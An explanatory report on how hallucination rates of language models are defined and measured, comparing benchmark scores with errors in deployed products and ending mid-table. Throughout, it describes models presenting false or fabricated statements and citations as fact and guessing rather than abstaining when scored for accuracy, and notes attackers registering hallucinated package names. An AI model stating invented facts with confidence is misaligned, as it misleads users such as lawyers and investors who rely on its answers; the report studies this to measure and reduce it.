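# Hallucination benchmarks and the errors observed in deployed AI systems

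## What is a hallucination rate, and how does it differ from errors in use?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Hallucination rates have fallen on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method, yet courts, newsrooms and journals keep recording fabricated citations and wrong answers from AI products in ordinary use.

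The two trends concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they appear to. The term "hallucination rate" can itself refer to several fractions, whose values can differ widely for the same set of answers.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Errors like this are easiest to study with closed-book questions, where the model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents, and the grader has the one right answer.

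Many products now search the web or read the user's files before answering, and the answer should be faithful to what they find as well as true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a statement that contradicts the supplied text an "intrinsic" hallucination. Its example is a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it. The usual term for a statement that the text neither supports nor refutes is "extrinsic".

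A statement without support in the documents may still be true. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) tested 18 configurations of AI agents on 230 financial questions taken from real requests and checked their claims in two stages. An automated auditor first looked for support in the agent's own record of searches and calculations, then for evidence that confirmed or refuted the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination only if it lacked support in the record and the evidence refuted it. If lack of support had been enough, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims, depending on the configuration, would have been false alarms. Under the same rule, if a search tool returns a wrong figure and the agent repeats it, the claim is not a hallucination because it is grounded in the record, though it would still mislead an investor who relied on it. What a benchmark measures therefore depends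 a good deal on how it defines hallucination, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also argues.

A fabricated citation refers to a case, paper or article that does not exist, or pairs a name with an identifier that belongs to something else. The best-known example is the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had generated. Anyone can catch a fabricated citation by looking up the reference. A separate error, citing a real source that does not support the claim attached to it, takes more work to catch.

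*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of the harder sort. A user has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An answer might say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule on the right topic that does set a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open. A program that checks only whether the cited rule exists would pass the answer.

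### One set of answers, several rates

In a hypothetical example, two models receive the same 100 closed-book questions. Each response is correct, wrong, or an abstention, where the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Abstained | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 28.6% | 15.8% |
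| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 75% |

Model B gives fewer wrong answers than Model A, and a smaller share of the answers it attempts are wrong. But it looks almost twice as bad on the last line, which measures only how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question. Model B can answer most of the questions, but it nearly always guesses when it can't.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's testing and safety, defines the "hallucination rate" on short factual questions as the share of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. OpenAI reports that one small model answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 26% of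 all questions, 33% of responses that were not correct, or 54% of the questions it attempted.

The rate over attempted questions is the natural one for a person reading an answer, since it is the chance that the answer is false. The rate over all questions is better for predicting how many wrong answers a batch of questions will produce. The rate over questions not answered correctly shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and it can stay high, or rise, while users see fewer errors. None of these rates is enough on its own, because a model that always abstained would be useless but would score zero over all questions and over questions not answered correctly, and its rate over attempted questions would be undefined.

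### Single claims and whole answers

Most answers in real use run to paragraphs and contain many claims, so researchers must decide whether to count wrong claims or answers that contain errors. The claim-level error rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error of a stated severity.

A simple formula links them if errors are independent, that is, if one wrong claim makes the next neither more nor less likely to be wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong and *n* the number of claims in the answer. Each claim is right with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

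1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance *p* that a claim is wrong is 1%, an answer with 7 claims has a 6.8% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has an 18.2% chance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) notes that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims.

The formula indicates the direction of the effect but predicts its size poorly. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and found that 4.5% of its claims were wrong, with about 7.2 correct claims per answer. With roughly 7.5 claims per answer in total, the formula predicts errors in 29% of answers, but the published figure is 4.8%. A large part of the gap may be due to different definitions, since the claim-level figure includes minor errors and the response-level figure counts only answers with a major one. Clustering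 probably explains some of the rest, though the published numbers are not enough to determine how much.

One reason errors cluster is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine out of ten questions, but 10% of its claims on the tenth are wrong. The average claim-level rate is still 1%. With 20 claims per answer, the model gives a flawed answer to the hard question 88% of the time, so the response-level rate across all ten questions is 8.8%, less than half of what the formula gives. A user who asks the hard question is much more likely to see an error than either average suggests.

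An early error can also lead a model to make further errors that it would otherwise have avoided. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with more false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

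This may not be common outside such questions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and found that an error made an error in the next fact only slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no detectable effect on later facts. Planting a false detail in the opening sentence also barely changed the accuracy of the rest. The two studies may differ because a biography is mostly a series of separate facts, whereas a justification has to agree with the answer it supports. The correlation also compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it misses the clustering of errors that occurs because some people are harder to write about than others.

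Zhao and colleagues found a different departure from the formula. The error rate per claim rose with length, with about 5.5% of facts wrong in 100-word biographies and 9.5% in 500-word ones. The model seems to give its more reliable facts first and then add less reliable ones. Clustering makes the formula's prediction too high, while using a per-claim error rate from short answers makes it too low for long ones.

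The two rates can also improve by different amounts, so a figure for "fewer hallucinations" is hard to interpret without knowing which rate it describes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Correcting one of three mistakes in an answer lowers the claim-level rate, but the answer still contains errors.

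A response-level rate also differs from an overall impression of quality. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, annotators rated the accuracy of whole responses and looked for errors section by section. They rarely gave low overall ratings, yet they found an error in at least one section of most responses. The correlation between the two measures was only −0.39.

### Error rate, total errors and uncaught errors

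Suppose a product gives *N* answers in a year and a share *r* of them contain an error, for a total of *N* × *r* flawed answers. If users catch a share *c* of those before acting on them, *N* × *r* × (1 − *c*) go uncaught. The error rate per answer, the total number of flawed answers and the number that go uncaught can move in opposite directions.

The error rate can fall while the number of uncaught errors rises, as an example with invented figures shows. In the first year, people get 1 million answers, 10% of them flawed, and catch 80% of the flawed ones. That makes 100,000 flawed answers, of which 20,000 go uncaught. Some years later, the error rate has fallen to 4%, but people get 10 million answers and catch only 70% of the flawed ones because they have come to trust the product. That makes 400,000 flawed answers, of which 120,000 go uncaught, six times as many as in the first year.

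A benchmark can directly estimate only *r*, and only for questions like its own. The number of answers depends on how many people use the product and what they use it for. The share of errors that users catch depends on what they check, which can't be measured by testing a model on its own.

The errors a check misses may also differ in kind from those it removes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system with an automatic verifier that accepted 14,274 claims. Experts reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without knowing the verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The experts found no invented medical content. The mistakes were small deviations from the guideline that a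 busy doctor could easily miss too, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

### Evidence from the field

Three kinds of evidence about errors in use relate to different parts of the product *N* × *r* × (1 − *c*).

Samples of production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a product, come closest to the true error rate. In practice, only the developer has them, and there are too many for people to grade by hand. For GPT-5, OpenAI used another model with web access as the grader, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked. The samples can also leave out some kinds of conversations. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules, OpenAI sampled only users who allow their data to be used for improving models and excluded conversations that went beyond text (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A factuality sample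 drawn this way would have the same gaps. A grader who finds an error in a transcript also usually cannot tell whether the user noticed it.

Conversations taken from production are not always a representative sample of it. The factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and the company warns readers to expect much higher error rates on them than in production. Such a set works well for comparing two models but can't be used to estimate *r*. The financial questions in *AgenticFinBench* also came from real users, but the researchers filtered and selected them, and they say the result is not a probability sample of production traffic.

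In a field audit, outsiders ask a deployed product questions and grade the answers. They don't need the developer's permission, and they can test the product as sold, with its search tools and citations. Because they know how many questions they asked, they can report an error rate. Taranukhin and Shwartz point to an earlier audit of legal research tools, which found that retrieving documents reduced wrong and badly supported answers but did not eliminate them. But if auditors favour hard or tricky questions, their error rate will be higher than the rate ordinary users encounter. Unless they also study users, they won't learn how many errors people catch.

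An incident count is a tally of errors that someone noticed and recorded, such as a list of court filings with fabricated citations. It proves that errors happen in real work and that the people responsible miss them, which neither a benchmark nor an audit can do. But it has no denominator, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and got right. It also leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody ever caught. The false cases in *Mata v. Avianca* are on record because the lawyers missed them and they were discovered later. The count can double because twice as many people use the tools, or because judges and opposing lawyers have started to look for errors, even while the error rate per answer falls.

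## How far have hallucination benchmark scores fallen?

On some public benchmarks, the best models now make a small fraction of the errors that models made in 2023. On others, the error rate has hardly changed, and several newer models did worse than the ones they replaced. Few benchmarks give comparable scores for the whole period, because their makers tend to change the questions once the best models get most of them right. A lower error rate may also reflect models declining to answer more often rather than answering more questions correctly.

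### Short closed-book questions

OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, in October 2024. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and OpenAI chose the questions to be hard for GPT-4. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. At launch, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered 62.5% correctly and 37% incorrectly. Both models attempted at least 99% of the questions, so the drop of about two fifths in wrong answers came from more correct answers rather than more abstentions.

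Some of SimpleQA's questions were duplicates or had faulty answers, so Google researchers cut it to a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on that set rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 45.5% to 27.9%. That share includes abstentions as well as wrong answers, but Gemini 3 Pro rarely abstained on other tests, so most of its misses were probably wrong answers.

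OpenAI notes that some models score close to 100% on SimpleQA. Those models presumably had web search, because closed-book scores are much lower. A near-perfect score with search shows that a model can look up a short fact with one clear answer, which is useful but different from recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

Hallucination rates rose in 2025 for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On PersonQA, its internal set of questions about public figures, the company reported rates of 16% for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones.

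The explanation is correct but incomplete, and it makes the result sound more harmless than it was. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% of them and o3 on only 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The error rate on attempted questions rose from 25% to 36%, so an answer from o3 was more likely to be wrong, even though o3 answered more questions correctly overall.

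### Long answers

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure errors in longer text. A model writes a biography of someone with a Wikipedia page, a program splits the biography into short factual statements, and a checker determines whether Wikipedia supports each one. The score is the share of supported statements, so one minus the score is the error rate per statement. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. The method is a little harsh because it counts a true statement as an error if Wikipedia omits it.

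LongFact, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, is broader, with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the automatic checker uses Google Search instead of a single encyclopedia. The checker's labels matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 statements. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the checker correct in 76.

A model could get a perfect claim-level score by writing one safe sentence, and LongFact's scoring formula guards against this. Let *S* be the number of supported statements in an answer, *P* the share of its statements that are supported, and *K* the number of facts a reader would like to have. Recall is *R* = *S*/*K*, capped at 1, and the score combines the two:

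F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With *K* = 64, an answer with 9 supported statements out of 10 scores 0.24, while one with 60 out of 75 scores 0.86 despite its higher error rate.

Developers who quote a "hallucination rate" on LongFact usually report only the share of false claims and leave out recall. That share has fallen steeply. ChatGPT's original FActScore result implies that 42% of its statements were unsupported, while OpenAI reported rates in the low single digits for GPT-5 on both LongFact and FActScore. Better models may not account for the whole difference.

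The 2023 and 2025 checkers are different programs. Claims also get less reliable as an answer gets longer, as Zhao and colleagues found for biographies, so a model that writes less will score better.

### Answers based on supplied documents

A model writing a summary is given the source text, so any statement the text doesn't support is an error of faithfulness. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run a leaderboard of such errors since 2023. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and a detection model flags the summaries that contain something the article doesn't support. The score is a response-level rate, meaning the share of summaries flagged.

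In the first edition, which used about 1,000 mostly short texts, GPT-4's hallucination rate was 3% in 2023, and the best rate had fallen to about 0.7% by 2025. That is about seven flagged summaries, so a few mistakes by the detection model can reorder the top of the table. The test can no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

Vectara then switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, many of them much longer and from fields such as law and medicine, and gave the models a more precise prompt. Hallucination rates rose sharply, and several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made errors in more than 10% of their summaries. The old and new rates come from different texts, so the rise doesn't mean that models got worse.

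Longer summaries contain more claims and so more chances of error, but this can explain only part of the rise. If errors are independent, length alone would raise the share of summaries with errors from 0.7% to 10% only if the new summaries contained about 15 times as many claims. The longer, more technical articles probably also made each claim harder to get right. The 0.7% figure was accurate for short, news-like texts but was a poor guide to how the same technology would handle a long contract.

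Google's FACTS benchmark began in December 2024 with a similar task. The model answers a request using a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). A panel of AI judges checks whether the answer addresses the request, then whether the document supports it. The first check prevents a model from scoring well with safe but empty replies. A year later, Google expanded FACTS to four parts: grounding in documents, closed-book knowledge (which Google calls "parametric"), search, and questions about images.

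Gemini 3 Pro came first on the wider suite with 68.8%, and none of the 15 models reached 70%. Google DeepMind reported that it made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search and 35% fewer on closed-book knowledge. On grounding, however, it scored 69%, down from about 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can therefore get much better at knowing and finding facts while getting slightly worse at keeping to a document, and an average over the four parts does not show this.

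Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the benchmark on which its own model ranked first, and that the closed-book part treats Wikipedia as correct. The first objection is only a limited concern here, because Google had no reason to want the drop in grounding.

### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure knowledge and guessing together. The benchmark has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it.

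In the first results, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the top net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro, released days later, had the highest accuracy of any model and a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

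That 88% is a share of the responses that were not correct, not of all answers. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply the rate by one minus the accuracy:

wrong answers out of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56%. The model's 88% hallucination rate applies only to the other 44% of questions, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly (0.88 × 0.44). That is still a lot, but less than half the headline figure.

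The current version of the benchmark, v1.1, dates from October 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, is about 70% (22 out of 32). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of all questions.

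| Model and question set | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of responses not correct | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (original) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (original) | 56% | 39% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Like Model B in the earlier example, Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher "hallucination rate" than Claude 4.1 Opus, yet gives fewer wrong answers and nearly twice as many right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice for uses where a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

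The lowest hallucination rate on v1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it can't be above 46. Since Argon was wrong on at most 4% of all questions, it must have answered fewer than half correctly. The low hallucination rate is impressive as evidence of restraint, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores from v1.1 are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell. The company had also switched to a new grading model in August 2026, and it reported that better grading slightly raised scores on the affected tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

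Dropping easy questions affects the measures differently. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. If 30 of the questions it got right are removed, its accuracy falls from 70% to 57%, and its wrong answers rise from 20% to 29% of all questions. Its hallucination rate stays at 67%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right. Changes in the rate between versions must therefore come from the new or corrected questions, the grader, the model's settings or the model itself.

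Even so, these changes can't explain an improvement this large. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, even though the questions became harder for most models. The current leader gives far more right answers than the 2025 leader and about a seventh as many wrong ones. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, since scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

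### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and fill the package with harmful code. A test for this error can check each name against the registry, whereas most other hallucination tests require judging whether a statement is misleading.

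In the original study, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November. The share of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.80%.

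The drop looks large for open models, but the comparison is weak because it sets a single strong model against an average that included much weaker ones. Commercial models show little sign of progress. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study, had a rate of 3.59%, slightly lower than the best of the five newer models.

Even the small improvement over the 5.2% average may come from better checking. An earlier version of Churilov's analysis used a method closer to the original study's and gave rates of about 4.6% to 6.1%. Later corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the names they removed came from correct code in which a package's internal name differs from its registry name. The 2024 figures probably contain false alarms of this kind too.

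The ranking again depends on whether the rate is calculated per package named or per response. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package but the lowest per response, 2.15%, because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, and none of the five models could search a registry before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, especially when they run as coding agents that can look up a package name before using it.

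### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Models have learned facts faster than they have learned to abstain from answering. Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025, which OpenAI described in its post on why models hallucinate. Their argument covers where false statements come from and why later training fails to remove them.

A model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. A large enough model stops making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so the model has little basis for predicting one it has seen once or never. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

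Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is never worse, even at the 1-in-365 odds of guessing a birthday at random. Developers who pick models by these scores will tend to pick the ones that guess.

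OpenAI's example compares two small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, described earlier, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but its 51 extra attempts per 100 questions produced only 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

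The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50% and still rewards a model for answers that it thinks only slightly more likely right than wrong.

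A hypothetical model shows how much the scoring matters. It knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and if it guesses at the other 40, it gets 4 right. The last line of the table gives the points it would earn in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, which awards up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate.

| Scoring method | Abstains on the other 40 | Guesses at all 40 |
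|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 64 |
| Net score | 60 | 28 |
| Contribution to the Intelligence Index (out of 15) | 11.0 | 6.4 |

The same index also includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions. Models have to give a confidence figure with each answer, but only accuracy counts towards the score. A developer who wants a high place in the index therefore still has a reason to train models to guess for one part of it and not to guess for another. Kalai and colleagues warned of a similar problem when they wrote that adding a few new tests of uncertainty would not be enough.

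The comparison of o4-mini with its successor illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, since the two models differ in much more than the scores their developer was aiming for. Later events fit the argument better. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its index in January 2026. The next Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. If its accuracy stayed near 56%, wrong answers fell from 39% to 22% of all questions. Such a large change between two closely related models suggests that developers can reduce guessing when they choose to, though customer complaints could also have led Google to do so.

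The guessing argument explains errors on closed-book questions much better than errors in summaries. A model that adds an unsupported sentence to a summary could usually have left it out, and it had the correct facts in the document. Rewarding "I don't know" would do little to prevent that kind of error or the drop in Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score.

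## What happens when one model is measured both on benchmarks and on real conversations?

The benchmarks described so far give different estimates of how much models have improved, and none of them measures how often an ordinary ChatGPT answer is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports tests of the same models on public benchmarks and on prompts representative of real conversations. Depending on the benchmark, the error rate ranged from about a sixth of the rate in conversations to more than eight times that rate. The size of the improvement also varied, and some benchmarks did not detect any improvement for the faster of the two main GPT-5 models.

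### The reasoning model

GPT-5 combined gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that replaced o3, with gpt-5-main, a faster model that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI tested the reasoning models on LongFact and FActScore, which require long factual answers, and on SimpleQA, which has short questions. It also tested all four models on prompts representative of production traffic. The models could browse the web in every test below except SimpleQA.

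| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts, false claims | 4.5% | 0.7% | 84% |
| LongFact-Objects, false claims | 5.1% | 0.8% | 84% |
| FActScore, false claims | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| Production prompts, false claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Production prompts, answers with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 46% | 40% | 13% |

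In OpenAI's test on LongFact-Concepts, about one in 140 of gpt-5-thinking's claims was false, compared with one in 22 on production prompts. SimpleQA, by contrast, overstated how often the model makes errors in production. 40% of the model's SimpleQA answers were wrong, because the questions are hard by design and it couldn't look anything up, while only 4.8% of its answers to production prompts had a major error.

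SimpleQA also understates the improvement. o3 attempted essentially every question and got 54% right, while gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and abstained on about 5%. Wrong answers therefore fell by six percentage points, five from abstaining and one from more correct answers. On production prompts, however, the share of false claims fell by almost two thirds. A model with a search tool can make far fewer errors without having learned many more facts, if it searches better or is more selective about what it asserts.

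LongFact and FActScore have the opposite problem, because errors fell faster on them than on production prompts. The rate of false claims in production was 2.2 to 2.8 times the benchmark rate for o3, and 4.5 to 6.4 times for gpt-5-thinking. The gap between the two rates shrank from seven or eight percentage points to less than four. But multiplying the benchmark rate by two or three, which roughly worked for o3, would have given an estimate far too low for gpt-5-thinking.

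The two production measures also fell by different amounts, 65% for the claim-level rate and 78% for the response-level rate. Answer length explains a little of the gap. Based on OpenAI's counts of correct claims per answer, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer in total and gpt-5-thinking about 7.5, so false claims per answer fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.34, or 70%. The rest of the gap is probably because only the response-level rate excludes minor errors, and gpt-5-thinking seems to have cut major errors more than minor ones, though its errors may also have been concentrated in fewer answers.

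### The faster model

According to the card, the fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT, so its results were closer to what most people experienced. OpenAI's LongFact and FActScore results here are for models without browsing, while the production test again had browsing on.

| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts, false claims | 0.9% | 0.8% | −11% |
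| LongFact-Objects, false claims | 1.1% | 1.3% | +18% |
| FActScore, false claims | 5.6% | 6.9% | +23% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 52% | 47% | −10% |
| Production prompts, false claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | −26% |
| Production prompts, answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | −44% |

The LongFact changes are a fraction of a percentage point and may be noise, while FActScore got worse by more than a point. The share of answers with a major error nearly halved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, but a developer with only the LongFact and FActScore results would have had no reason to think gpt-5-main was more truthful.

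Some of that improvement came from shorter answers. gpt-5-main made about 16% fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, and fewer correct ones (5.9 instead of 6.8). But the error rate per claim also fell by a quarter, which shorter answers alone don't explain.

A more serious complication is that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively, so the production gain may come mostly from better searching, which a test without search can't detect. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, but it shows how much a closed-book result can differ from the behaviour of a product that searches.

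Without browsing, o3 made false claims much more often than GPT-4o on two benchmarks, at 5.9% against 0.9% on LongFact-Concepts and 24.2% against 5.6% on FActScore. On production prompts the two models were almost level, at 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Browsing probably explains much of how o3 caught up, since it cut the model's FActScore errors from 24.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI notes that many requests from companies that build directly on the models don't use browsing, so results without it still matter to those companies.

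So a benchmark can overstate or understate both a model's error rate and its improvement. LongFact overstated the improvement of gpt-5-thinking and understated that of gpt-5-main. No single correction factor would have converted the benchmark results into production results, even for models released by one company on the same day.

### What the grader does to the figures

All the production figures come from the grading model described earlier, which agreed with human reviewers on 75% of the claims they checked. Disagreement on a quarter of the claims would cast serious doubt on an error rate of 4.5% if both percentages were based on the same mix of claims, but they probably were not.

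The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. If the checked claims had been a random sample, at most 12.9% of them could be claims that only the grader marked as wrong. The remaining disagreements, at least 12.1% of all claims, would have to be errors that only people caught. But when OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. These figures and that finding are barely compatible, so the checked sample probably contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had marked as wrong. If so, the 75% agreement rate gives some idea of how disputable the grader's verdicts are, but it can't be turned into a margin of error around 4.5%.

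Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves because the same grader judged them all, but grader errors can still distort them. Suppose the grader catches every real error but also wrongly marks 2% of true claims as errors. The real error rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking would then be about 10.9% and 2.6% instead of 12.7% and 4.5%, and the reduction would be 77% instead of 65%. The measured reduction could also be too large, if the newer model's remaining mistakes were subtler and the grader missed a larger share of them.

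On LongFact and FActScore, the grader was o3. It listed the claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with up to three web searches per claim, and marked each as true, false or unsure. o3 therefore graded its own answers as well as those of its successor, gpt-5-thinking. Any bias towards its own answers would have narrowed the gap, so it can't explain why gpt-5-thinking came out so far ahead. The "unsure" option may matter more, because if only claims marked false count as errors, an invented detail too obscure to confirm or refute in three searches isn't counted.

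### From representative prompts to difficult ones

OpenAI kept testing on representative prompts for the rest of 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the GPT-5.2 reasoning model did as well as its predecessors, or slightly better, on such prompts. With browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news.

In its launch post the same day, OpenAI reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. With search, the share with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%. These results are for the highest reasoning setting and are presumably better than what most people got, because OpenAI described its lowest settings in a later card as capturing "the vast majority of usage".

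The choice of GPT-5.1 as the baseline also helped. Aigazine, a news site that reported the values from the GPT-5.2 card's chart, gives these rates for the reasoning models:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
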